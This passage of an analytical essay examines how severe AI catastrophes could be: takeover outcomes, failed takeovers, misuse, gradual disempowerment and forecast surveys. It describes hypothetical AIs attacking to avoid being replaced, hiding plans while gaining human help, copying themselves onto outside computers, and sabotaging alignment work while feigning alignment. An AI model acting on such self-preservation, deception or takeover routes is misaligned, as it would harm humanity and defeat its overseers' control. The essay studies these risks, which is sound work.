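This is reasonable advice for someone choosing whether to work on AI safety, but the decision is closer for a planner weighing AI's benefits against its risks. If the chance of takeover is 20%, Greenblatt's estimate implies 800 million expected deaths and Levin's about 1.4 billion. A planner who counts only people alive today could accept nearly twice as much risk of takeover under Greenblatt's estimate as under Levin's, if survivors lived about as well as they would have otherwise.

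A participant in the 2023 discussion gave another reason for precision. Most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. A speaker who is only confident that humanity will lose the galaxies would mislead them by saying that they will almost certainly die. The participant compared this to climate activists saying that a missed emissions target would soon kill everyone. Soares rejected the charge, saying he saw no plausible future after such a takeover that didn't involve what he would call death.

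### The lives of the survivors

An AI takeover that leaves survivors could still kill almost everyone. *quick polls on agi doom* includes a scenario in which an AI keeps about a thousand people on a space station forever. More than 99.9999% of humanity would be dead, so by death toll this outcome belongs with extinction. In another scenario, about a thousand people wait in a bunker while the AI's expansion overheats the Earth, and their descendants eventually repopulate it. An AI might instead freeze everyone and thaw them once the planet had cooled, in which case nobody would have to die.

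One poll respondent thought most outcomes in the middle couldn't last. The respondent wrote that people who are powerless, useless and in the way "just end up dead". The poll's author replied that humans have wiped out close competitors but have spared many other species that are a slight nuisance.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's concern for people, if it had any, to become mixed up with its other preferences. Humans who love nature might still want to rid it of parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that liked humans might want to change humans too. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists ways that caring a little could go wrong. An AI might grant every human wish without safeguards until someone wished for the end of humanity. It might force people to live by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or decide that all animals count almost equally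 and build a paradise for nematodes. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions. People would live comfortably in some of these scenarios, though in others survival might be worse than death.

An AI could also end humanity without killing anyone, by letting people live out their natural lives but preventing them from having children. Greenblatt didn't count this as killing in his 2023 figures, but it would be extinction under the 2025 definition, because everyone would be dead within 300 years as a result of the takeover.

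In the best of these futures, humanity survives in a reserve, perhaps the Earth or the whole solar system. Nobody has died, and people might be healthier and richer than they are today. They could govern their own towns and raise their children as they liked. But the AI would control nearly everything else about their future, including how much space and energy they had, what they could build, and whether the reserve continued to exist. One star system out of $10^{22}$ is also a negligible share of what humanity might have had. Yudkowsky and Soares call confinement to such a "terrarium" a tragedy on a cosmic scale, even if the people inside are happy. Those people would also have no way to protect themselves if the AI changed its mind, so everyone could still be killed later even if nobody died in the takeover itself.

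## Failed takeovers and deliberate misuse

If the takeover failed, survivors would have much better prospects because people would still control their future, although they might first have to recover from a huge disaster. The size of the disaster would depend on how far the AI got. If its developers caught it copying itself onto outside computers, there might be no deaths. If they caught it after it had shut down power grids, people would die in hospitals and cold houses. If it was already using weapons, it might kill a large part of the population before anyone defeated it.

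An AI might attempt a takeover even if it expected to fail. Suppose its developers plan to replace it next month with a model that has different goals. Waiting would give it no chance of getting what it wants, so an attempt with a 5% chance of success could be its best option. If many AIs in this position tried, about 19 in 20 would fail.

In a simple model with invented numbers, an attack kills 800 people if the first line of defence holds, and each line it breaks through multiplies the death toll by ten. An attack that breaks through seven lines kills all 8 billion people.

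| Deaths | Each line has a 50% chance of holding | Same, but an AI that breaks three lines always breaks the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 50% | 50% |
| 8,000 | 25% | 25% |
| 80,000 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 800,000 | 6.3% | 0 |
| 8 million | 3.1% | 0 |
| 80 million | 1.6% | 0 |
| 800 million | 0.8% | 0 |
| 8 billion | 0.8% | 12.5% |

In the middle column, an attack that gets past the third line is 15 times as likely to stop short of extinction as to kill everyone, while in the last column it never stops short. Levin's two-peaked forecast depends on something like the last column, which is reasonable for a superintelligence because it would probably beat every defence. The middle column suits a limited AI better. Being good at breaking into computers doesn't help much against an army, so getting past one line is weaker evidence that such an AI will get past the next.

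Limited AI could also kill many people without trying to take over. In a 2023 essay, the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that AI could accidentally cause the deaths of "many, potentially even millions, of people", for example if a military built it into a system that can launch nuclear weapons by itself. They thought such accidents were more likely with flawed systems than with superintelligent ones.

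Forecasters consider a much smaller accident or attack more likely than not. In the Forecasting Research Institute's mid-2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause \$100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Participants most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure. Some minor incidents have already happened. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that models in its 2026 cyber tests showed autonomy and deception in the real world without being specifically prompted to.

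### Aims, means and luck

When people use AI to do harm on purpose, their own aims usually limit the damage. An extortionist wants someone to pay, and a government at war wants its own people to live. Very few people want everyone dead, and those who do have so far lacked the means. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to bring about an apocalypse and had trained scientists and plenty of money, but its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed about a dozen people.

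AI could make such people more capable. In a December 2026 test by the AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened simulated company network in all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). However, the model's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

The most detailed forecasts of misuse are about biological attacks. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the chance that an individual or a very small group will deliberately start an epidemic at about 0.15% a year without advanced AI help, and about 1% a year with it if nobody adds safeguards. Both figures are very uncertain, and the second could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five top forecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimates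 were a little lower, at 0.1% without AI help and 0.6% with it.

Luck matters a great deal in these estimates. Righetti expects only about one attack in five to turn into an epidemic, and the epidemic could then kill anywhere from 100,000 to 10 million people, with a central estimate of 2.5 million. Even 10 million deaths would be a severity of only about 0.001 on the death-toll scale. (Righetti leaves out attacks by states, which have far greater means.)

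The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* covers every kind of human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Its 46 experts in biology and biosecurity gave a median chance of 0.3% for such an epidemic in 2028. This rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, although most participants hadn't expected it until after 2030. If the risk stayed at 1.5% a year for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be 14%.

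The experts thought safeguards could prevent most of the increase. In a related scenario, their median estimate of the risk fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies made their safeguards harder to evade and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

Some surveys make the danger sound larger because they use a low threshold for catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Westerman and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks. The experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, assuming no additional measures against AI risk. But according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, \$100 billion in damage, or a collapse of democratic norms, so an outcome could count as catastrophic without killing anyone.

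### The sizes of past pandemics and wars

Disasters that didn't involve AI have also varied widely in scale. The flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 each killed roughly 0.1% of the world's population or less, and Covid-19 killed perhaps 0.2–0.4%. The 1918 flu may have killed 50 million people, nearly 3% of everyone alive, and the Black Death may have killed a tenth of humanity or more. Most wars kill thousands or tens of thousands of people, but the Second World War killed about 3% of humanity. No known pandemic or war has killed most of the world's population, so the death tolls don't form a second cluster near 100%.

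Lewis Fry Richardson, an English scientist who collected statistics on wars in the 1940s, found that wars became only about three times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths. This pattern surely doesn't continue all the way up to extinction, because wars usually end when one side gives up, and because the last survivors would be much harder to reach than the first victims. If it did continue, about one in nine of the wars that killed at least 80 million people would kill everyone. But the pattern does mean that a few huge wars account for most of the deaths. Wars that are ten times as deadly are about a third as likely, so they add more than three times as many expected deaths.

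The death toll from a single disease can also have a long tail. In *Bird Flu*, a group of forecasters gave a median estimate of about 670 human deaths from the virus, but a 20% chance of more than 120,000 and a 10% chance of more than a million. They thought the virus would most likely never take hold in humans, but they expected 910,000 deaths on average if there were 10,000 confirmed cases of human-to-human transmission. These forecasts roughly form two clusters, one for a virus that dies out and one for a pandemic, and both are very close to zero on a scale where 1 is extinction.

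The historical record cannot include a disaster that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to write about it. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, notes that the distant past included cataclysms that might have wiped out humans if they had happened today. The absence of a peak near total loss in that record is therefore good evidence about ordinary wars and pandemics, but weaker evidence about events unlike anything in human history.

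### How hard it is to kill everyone

Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who doubts that killing every last person would be easy, led a 2025 study with an engineer and a mathematician on whether an AI could kill everyone. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They did not consider whether an AI would try to kill everyone. In Scientific American, Vermeer describes their findings on nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

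Nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. People live too far apart for the explosions to reach everyone, and there aren't enough weapons to contaminate all the farmland. The fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

The team did find pandemics a plausible extinction threat. But a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To cause extinction, an AI would have to reach even communities that had cut themselves off. Noviny.sk's *Riziko vyhynutia ľudstva v dôsledku umelej inteligencie je vyššie ako 10 percent* (2026) reports that leading British virus experts took a similar view in September 2026, calling AI-aided biological weapons a real risk but extinction unlikely, though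 not impossible.

Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone either, because people could move to cooler places, even the poles. But the RAND team found that an AI could in principle heat the planet until nowhere was habitable. Vermeer stresses that none of these extinction scenarios could happen by accident.

The team concluded that an AI could deliberately kill everyone only if it met four conditions. It would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help it while hiding its plans for long enough, and keep running without human support.

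A failed attempt to cause human extinction could still be one of the worst disasters in history. If people discovered what an AI was doing halfway through, they might stop it with half of humanity already dead. If the AI still needed human support, it might break down before it finished. The four requirements therefore make extinction less likely, but an AI that meets only some of them could still kill many people.

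### Recovery after a collapse

On the death-toll scale, a disaster that left 800,000 people alive would have a severity of 0.9999. Its effect on the long-run value of the future would depend on whether the survivors' descendants rebuilt an advanced civilisation, which is harder than keeping the species alive. They would have some advantages over the first farmers, including books, crops bred for high yields, and refined metal in the ruins of cities. But most of the easily reached coal and oil is gone, and a scattered population might not have enough people with the necessary skills. A second disaster could also kill them all while their numbers were low.

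Recovery would take around 10,000 years if it took as long as the first rise from farming to industry. That is a short delay in a future of many millions of years, so a planner who doesn't discount the future could regard the long-run loss as small, although Jones's planner, who does discount it, could not. In a growth model, the death of 99.99% of people is close enough to extinction for a binary term to describe it well. Death tolls of 5% or 30% are a bigger problem for the binary term.

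### An opponent that adapts

A remote village might escape a pandemic by closing its roads, but an AI that noticed the village could try something else.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* makes a related objection to the study. It argues that once an AI had control, it could easily kill off a population even with simple technology, as past genocides show, and that it would have no need to hurry, because people would probably never regain control.

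Genocides support part of this argument. Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered about two-thirds of Europe's Jews within a few years. No war or pandemic has killed nearly as large a share of humanity. The genocide ended because other countries defeated Germany. If an AI controlled the whole world, no other country would be left to stop it.

However, this objection applies to an AI that has already taken over. RAND's requirements are mostly about an AI that still has to hide from people and get their help, and an AI whose takeover fails never gets unlimited time to hunt down survivors. Its opponents can also adapt, for example by disconnecting networks, moving people out of cities or destroying the data centers it runs on. An adaptive enemy therefore makes total loss much more likely after a successful takeover, but a failed takeover can still end in partial loss.

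Estimates of extinction risk from AI can differ by a factor of more than a thousand depending on the comparison chosen. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff looks at how often events that might resemble the arrival of superhuman AI have caused extinction. For known threats to humanity, including asteroids, supernovas and biological warfare, the average chance of human extinction over 50 years is about 0.005%. When a much more capable species arrives, an average of about 7% of other species go extinct. Freitas-Groff notes that AI is likely to do more damage than accidental threats because it can pursue goals.

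Richards and colleagues reject the comparison with species. They argue that species have driven others extinct by competing for resources, by hunting, or by changing the environment, and that higher intelligence was not the deciding factor. For instance, the spread of plants may have helped cause a mass extinction of animals, which were probably more intelligent. Like AI Impacts, they point out that AI depends on people. They accept that full automation of the supply chain could change this, but expect many opportunities to intervene before then. Their argument is more convincing for a limited AI than for a superintelligence that could build its own factories.

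### Leaving smaller disasters out of a model

A defender of the binary extinction term could accept that smaller disasters will happen and still leave them out of the calculation. One reason is that misuse and failed takeovers mostly involve limited AI, so they would tend to come before superintelligence. If they would happen whether or not anyone later builds superintelligence, they don't affect the choice of whether to build it.

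This works for a decision about superintelligence alone. But the planners in most growth models are deciding about AI that raises growth from the start, so they can't count the benefits of limited AI while ignoring its disasters. Discounting gives early disasters extra weight, since at 3% a year, a death in 5 years counts about twice as much as a death in 30 years. People might also handle later systems more carefully after an early disaster, which would change the chance of extinction.

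Defenders can also reply that the smaller disasters do very little harm compared with extinction. This is clearly true of some of them. Righetti estimates that lone attackers with AI help would cause about 14,000 expected deaths a year, the same expected toll as a 1 in 570,000 annual chance of extinction. Over 50 years, that is 700,000 expected deaths, compared with 80 million from a single 1% chance of extinction.

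Larger disasters are harder to ignore. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI disaster that kills 5% of humanity. The expected number of deaths is

$$0.10 \times 0.05 \times 8\text{ billion} = 40\text{ million} = 0.005 \times 8\text{ billion}$$

so in expected deaths the disaster is equivalent to a 0.5% chance of extinction. Whether a model can leave it out depends on how likely extinction is.

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths from extinction | Expected deaths from the smaller disaster | Share of the total left out |
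|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | 40 million | 5% |
| 1% | 80 million | 40 million | 33% |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 40 million | 83% |

The smaller disaster hardly matters to someone as pessimistic as Levin, but it accounts for most of the expected deaths for someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely. It can also matter when the extinction risk is close to a model's cutoff. At a risk aversion of 3, Jones's planner accepts an extinction risk of up to 1.9%, and a disaster equivalent to a 0.5% extinction risk would use up more than a quarter of that.

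These figures count only deaths, so they leave out what happens to the living standards of the other 95%. A planner who cared only about the distant future could still reasonably ignore the disaster if humanity recovered fully.

A third option is to give smaller disasters their own term. If $d$ is the expected share of people they kill when humanity avoids extinction, and deaths are their only cost, Jones's planner would adopt AI when

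$$(1-p)(1-d)\,W_{AI} > W_0$$

With a 1% chance of extinction and a $d$ of 0.5%, the planner would multiply the welfare from successful AI by about 0.985 instead of 0.99. Adding $d$ keeps $p$ as the probability of extinction and makes the model only slightly more complicated. But $W_{AI}$ would also have to be lower if the disaster wrecked ports, power stations and factories, because the survivors would be poorer and growth might take years to resume.

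## Gradual loss of human control

Humans could lose control of their future over several decades, without an attack or any deaths that anyone could trace to AI. This gradual disempowerment is harder to fit into a binary extinction term because there may never be a moment when the catastrophe happens, whereas a failed takeover or an engineered epidemic has a date and a death toll.

### Why institutions might stop serving people

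*Gradual Disempowerment* starts from the fact that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they can't run without them. Firms need workers and paying customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and enough consent to avoid a revolt. A culture that left its members too poor or sick to work would lose out to others, so the cultures that survive mostly keep people alive and productive.

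This pressure weakens once AI can do the same work better or more cheaply. That can happen without any AI seeking power and without a sudden jump in AI abilities. A company replaces its accountants because its rivals have replaced theirs, and a ministry lets AI draft its rules because the drafts are better and arrive sooner. Each decision makes sense to the person who makes it, but together they remove much of institutions' reason to keep people satisfied. People might keep their votes and legal rights but find them harder to enforce, since nobody has to give in to a strike by workers they don't need.

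Losses of human control in one system speed up losses in the others. Suppose AI companies come to pay most of a country's taxes. The government listens to them more and to voters less, so it does less to protect people's incomes. Meanwhile, AI-made news and entertainment persuade people that handing more decisions to AI is sensible, so people stop objecting. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of control could become global and permanent, and might end in extinction.

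Oil states offer a partial precedent. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), a proposal to tax the use of AI, compares the future to countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the government relies on oil income and needs little of its citizens' work. Its claim that most of their citizens live in "abject poverty" is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries, though their people have little say in government. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it saves much of the income in a public fund. So a government that doesn't depend on its people's work may treat them well or badly, and the institutions it starts with seem to matter a lot.

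### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two routes to catastrophe. A *decisive* risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing control, that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. An *accumulative* risk comes from many smaller disruptions that weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

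Kasirzadeh illustrates the second with a story set in 2040. Fake videos have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals hack household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society could cope with any one of these problems, but together they leave it so fragile that a modest shock can set off a chain of failures. The crisis worsens, with partial recoveries, until the final collapse.

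This story can be reconciled with a binary term because, although the causes build up slowly, the collapse is an event, and a forecaster could give a probability for it. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario doesn't need a collapse, since the economy could grow every year while people's influence over it shrank.

### Putting a probability on a slow decline

Suppose two forecasters expect the same future. The share of important decisions that people make falls by two percentage points a year, from 90% in 2030 to 10% in 2070, and stays there. One forecaster calls it a catastrophe when the share drops below 50%, which happens just after 2050. The other calls it a catastrophe only when the share drops below 5%, which never happens. The first forecaster therefore puts the chance of catastrophe by 2060 at 100%, and the second puts it at 0%.

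*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a stricter test for permanent disempowerment. Human agency must score low on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means strong and effective influence, and people must also have lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. The second condition excludes ordinary delegation, which people can reverse, but it is very hard to check at the time because nobody knows whether a power is gone for good until someone tries to take it back.

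In their RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) see the danger as being that "no single change appears catastrophic". They recommend tracking how many humans belong to the groups whose agreement settles a decision, and testing whether an organisation could restore human decision-making if it had to. Both are measured on a continuous scale, so a planner would need to convert each measurement into a yes or no before using a binary term.

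### Where the process could stop

In the mildest case, people end up in *comfortable dependence*, living on income from machines they no longer understand or direct. If the economy grew a thousandfold while the share that humans could spend fell to 1%, people would still be ten times richer than before.

People might instead live in *poverty beside a rich machine economy*. Those who earn no wages and own little would have to bid for land and energy against companies that could use both to run computers. If landowners earned more from solar panels than from wheat, food would become expensive no matter how rich the economy became.

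The process could also end in *slow extinction*, perhaps because people had fewer and fewer children in a world that no longer needed them. If each generation were half the size of the last, 8 billion people would fall to about 1,000 in 23 generations, or roughly 700 years.

| Resting point | Death toll | Living standards of survivors | Long-run value of the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable dependence | 0 | 0, as people may be richer than today | possibly near 1 |
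| Poverty beside a rich machine economy | anything from 0 to large, if people can't afford food | large loss | probably near 1 |
| Slow extinction through falling births | 0 | anything from 0 to near 1 until the end | near 1 |

Slow extinction scores zero for deaths because everyone dies of ordinary causes.

The poverty case would be hard to score even in a growth model that included it. If consumption fell from Jones's \$40,000 a year to \$4,000, Jones's formula implies that a year of life would lose 38% of its value with log utility. At a risk aversion of 2 it would lose 150%, making life worse than death. Billions of people live on less than \$4,000 a year, and few of them would say their lives are worse than death, so the formula, which Jones fitted to American valuations of life, isn't reliable at such low consumption.

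The speed of the decline matters too. Suppose that wellbeing would otherwise stay constant, but instead falls steadily for 50 years and then levels off. At a 3% discount rate, a decline that leaves people 10% worse off reduces total welfare by about 5%. One that leaves them 40% worse off reduces it by 21%, and one that destroys everything reduces it by 52%. Under a binary term with immediate doom, each of these declines would count as a loss of either 0 or 100%.

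### Extinction risk that rises with consumption

Growiec and Prettner include a slow danger in their model of growth after a takeover. They imagine an AI that starts out aligned but can't correct its goals, so it ignores the side effects of the growth it creates. These include physical effects, such as pollution and deadlier weapons, and psychological ones, such as the loss of agency and purpose. Growiec and Prettner class this danger as accumulative in Kasirzadeh's sense and say it could take the form of gradual disempowerment.

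They represent it with a *hazard rate* $m(t)$, the rate at which extinction strikes at time $t$ if humanity has survived until then. In one version the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption:

$$m(t) = \varepsilon \log C(t)$$

Here $C(t)$ is consumption as a multiple of subsistence, and $\varepsilon$ sets how strongly consumption adds to the danger. If consumption grows at a steady rate $g$, the hazard rises by the same amount, $\varepsilon g$, every year. For an economy that starts at subsistence, the chance of surviving to time $t$ is $e^{-\varepsilon g t^2/2}$. Adding up these chances over all future years gives humanity's expected lifespan:

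$$ET = \int_0^\infty e^{-\varepsilon g t^2/2}\,dt = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2\varepsilon g}}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, humanity lasts 125 years on average with 10% growth and 72 years with 30% growth. Quadrupling the growth rate halves the expected lifespan. Extinction is eventually certain because the hazard keeps rising.

People still in charge might prevent this. Growiec and Prettner adapt the idea from work by the economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, in which a richer society spends more on safety, so the danger first rises and then falls. In Growiec and Prettner's version, the AI spends nothing on safety because its values became fixed before anyone noticed the problem.

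With log utility, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, their planner accepts an $\varepsilon$ of up to about 0.0009. At a risk aversion of 1.5 or 2, the largest acceptable value is too small to distinguish from zero with their numerical method, and they conclude that the planner should never build such an AI. Based on a rough calculation from their inputs, the limit is about four in a million when risk aversion is 1.5.

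They also try a version in which the hazard levels off. At a risk aversion of 1.5, the planner accepts a ceiling of at most 0.0088% a year, or about 1 in 11,000. Humanity would last around 11,000 years on average at that level. Yet the same planner would accept an AI that was certain to end humanity after 196 years. Because the planner discounts the future, most of its welfare lies in the first few decades. A steady hazard puts some of the risk in those decades, while a fixed date two centuries away puts none there.

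Much of this "mounting" risk is present from the start. In the version where the hazard levels off, it is already at 90% of its ceiling on the day of the takeover, because consumption in the model begins at about 47,000 times subsistence. In the other version, with $\varepsilon$ at 0.001, the hazard begins at about 1.1% a year and takes 36 years of 30% growth to double. Expected lifespan at that growth rate is then 47 years instead of 72.

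The rising hazard means that catastrophe could come at any of a range of dates, but it is still total when it comes. One could instead read the survival probability as the share of wellbeing that people still have at time $t$, since a 70% chance of full welfare has the same expected value as a guaranteed 70% of full welfare. But a hazard that keeps rising drives that share to zero, so even on this reading the model can't describe a decline that stops with people living comfortably but dependent on AI.

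### Whether the middle can last

Defenders of the two-outcome form can reply that these intermediate outcomes would only be temporary. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz expects people to lose control by default even if developers solve alignment, and doubts that humanity would survive for long afterwards. He adds that "gradual" might mean only a few years.

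The researcher Tom Davidson gives a different reason in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. A slow loss of control without a seizure of power seems to require AIs that stay somewhat misaligned for years. During those years, millions of superintelligent AIs would be working on alignment. If they were aligned well enough to make progress, each generation would make the next better aligned. If they weren't, they might sabotage the work and pretend to be aligned, which would lead to an ordinary takeover. Davidson calls these outcomes "two basins of attraction", though he allows that a middling level of alignment might persist.

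Some recent modelling also finds sharp thresholds. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) assumes that people need some skill to learn more, need practice to learn, and forget what they don't use. In the model, people who delegate more to AI practise less, so their skills decline and they have more reason to delegate. This produces two stable states, autonomy and dependence, with a sudden and irreversible shift between them once AI becomes capable enough. As evidence of lost skill, the paper cites doctors who used AI for 12 weeks to look for precancerous growths in the bowel. Their detection rate was 21% lower when the AI was taken away.

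*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models how firms combine human and AI workers, and finds a similar pattern in employment. Firms may first reduce their share of human workers gradually. Then, when AI production becomes cheaper than human production, a whole industry switches at once, so unemployment rises slowly before it spikes.

Neither model shows that wellbeing would fall into two clusters. People who have forgotten how to do long division live as well as those who remember, and people without jobs may be rich or poor depending on who owns the machines. A threshold means the change may be sudden, but it doesn't indicate how bad life would be afterward.

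Even if every intermediate state eventually ended in extinction, the delay would matter in a growth model. At a 3% discount rate, two centuries of comfortable life provide 99.75% of the welfare of a comfortable future that never ends. Mowshowitz's reply therefore supports using a binary extinction term only if the intermediate state lasts years or decades rather than centuries.

### Ownership, votes and aligned AI

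Another reply is that people could hold the process at a level that is still good for them. Davidson points out that income would not disappear along with wages. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs earn wages, competition among endlessly copied AIs might push those wages down to the cost of running the AIs, and governments could tax whatever remained. People would also still choose what to watch and buy, and could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. Because the loss would be slow, they would have time to respond.

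Voting might help too. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal framework for AI agents, notes that humans would still elect representatives and could regulate AI or redistribute its profits, for instance to people who lost their jobs. The token tax proposal says governments should pass token taxes early, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. A reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* asks what would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to feed starving voters instead of serving the machines.

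These protections depend on one another. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but someone who lives entirely on dividends has nothing to fall back on if the state stops enforcing their claim. Ownership on paper may also mean little. Britain's tax authority collects money in the King's name, but the King doesn't decide how to spend it. (English kings did not lose their power quietly, however. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him beheaded, which suggests that those who are losing power tend to notice.)

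One of Kulveit's co-authors, commenting on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, says that even a fully loyal AI for every person might not be enough. Countries in an arms race could each have a brilliant AI diplomat, and these diplomats might negotiate an end to the race or compete to be the first to commit to a threat. The co-author thinks much depends on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter.

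Davidson thinks that a few people are much more likely to end up with extreme power than everyone is to lose it. He guesses that if developers solve alignment, total disempowerment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. (He does sketch a case for it, in which people come to see AIs' own projects as a good use of resources and resent anyone who warns them, and says he found it more convincing than he had expected.)

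Growth models would leave out much of the damage from concentrated power. Suppose 100 people each consume 1 unit, and AI raises the total to 1,000. If one person takes 950.5 units and the other 99 get half a unit each, average consumption rises tenfold even though almost everyone consumes half as much as before. Jones's planner looks only at the average, so it would count this as a large improvement.

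### An unproven mechanism

No society has tried to run without human work, so the evidence for gradual disempowerment is indirect. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies real conversations with AI for signs that the AI distorts people's beliefs or leads them to act against their own values. It treats the loss of human control in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario as more permanent and structural than anything in a single conversation. Someone who trusts a chatbot too much can stop using it, but no individual can make the economy need workers again.

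Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both describe feedback that worsens the danger but leave out feedback that would slow it down. The societies they describe slide towards catastrophe with little opposition. Historically, people have fought back against machines that threatened their livelihoods. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811–12, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička adds that the workers threatened by AI are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules protecting their work from AI.

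Resistance to AI could change the outcome without succeeding everywhere, although the Luddites lost and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to be able to contain a revolt. Jedlička expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so that some paths branch off or reverse. He also thinks fear of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before that AI exists, which would add deaths to a scenario that otherwise has few.

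If this criticism is right, permanent, worldwide disempowerment is less likely, but the case for the binary term is no stronger. If countries with 60% of the world's people kept control of their institutions and the rest did not, the world's loss would be partial even if each country's were all or nothing. Such a split might not last, because countries that handed everything to AI could outgrow the others and dominate them. Whether they did would depend on how much human control actually reduces growth, and Growiec and Prettner assume that the reduction is very large.

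## What surveys and forecasts show about the spread of outcomes

A partial disaster can be easy to describe but too unlikely to matter in a model. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so the only numbers available are people's expectations. Nearly all forecasts have a large peak where AI kills few people or none. They differ on whether the remaining probability is concentrated at extinction or spread across less severe outcomes. Most surveys can't show which of these people expect, because they ask for a single probability of extinction "or similar", but a few let people choose among several outcomes.

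### From extremely good to extremely bad

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median researcher gave 5% to the worst outcome, and the average was 9%.

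About 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes. Even among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. But this doesn't show that respondents thought intermediate outcomes unlikely, because someone who gave 20% to every outcome would also have given some probability to both extremes.

Earlier rounds give more detail on the middle outcomes. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) report that the median answers in 2016 were 20% for extremely good, 25% for good, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad and 5% for extremely bad. *Forecasting AI Progress* also describes a 2019 survey in which the average answers were 18% for neutral, 16% for "on balance bad" and 7% for extremely bad, which leaves 59% for the two good outcomes. In both years, the probabilities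 fall from neutral to bad to extremely bad, with no second peak at the bad end.

That is only weak evidence against two clusters in long-run value. "On balance bad" could mean a lasting dictatorship or a world slightly worse than one without AI, and "extremely good" could mean a tenth of what humanity might achieve or nearly all of it, so these answers can't test Dichotomy.

The 2023 respondents also answered a separate question about the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Depending on the wording, the average was between 14% and 19%. This is odd, because both should count as extremely bad, an outcome that averaged only 9%. Perhaps people give an outcome a higher probability when they don't have to divide 100% between it and four others. Some may also think disempowerment would be bad but not extremely bad. The medians were much closer,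 at 5% or 10%, so most of the difference comes from people who gave very high answers. A survey that asked only about extinction or disempowerment would make the worst outcome look nearly twice as likely.

These answers also date from October 2023, although a journal published the version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in October 2025. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers gave even odds of such machines being possible moved 13 years earlier. The average probability they gave to "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, so expecting powerful AI sooner did not make them more pessimistic about it.

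### What share of catastrophes would be extinctions

Forecasts of deaths are more useful for a model that counts lives. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* presents the results of a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 for experts and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000.

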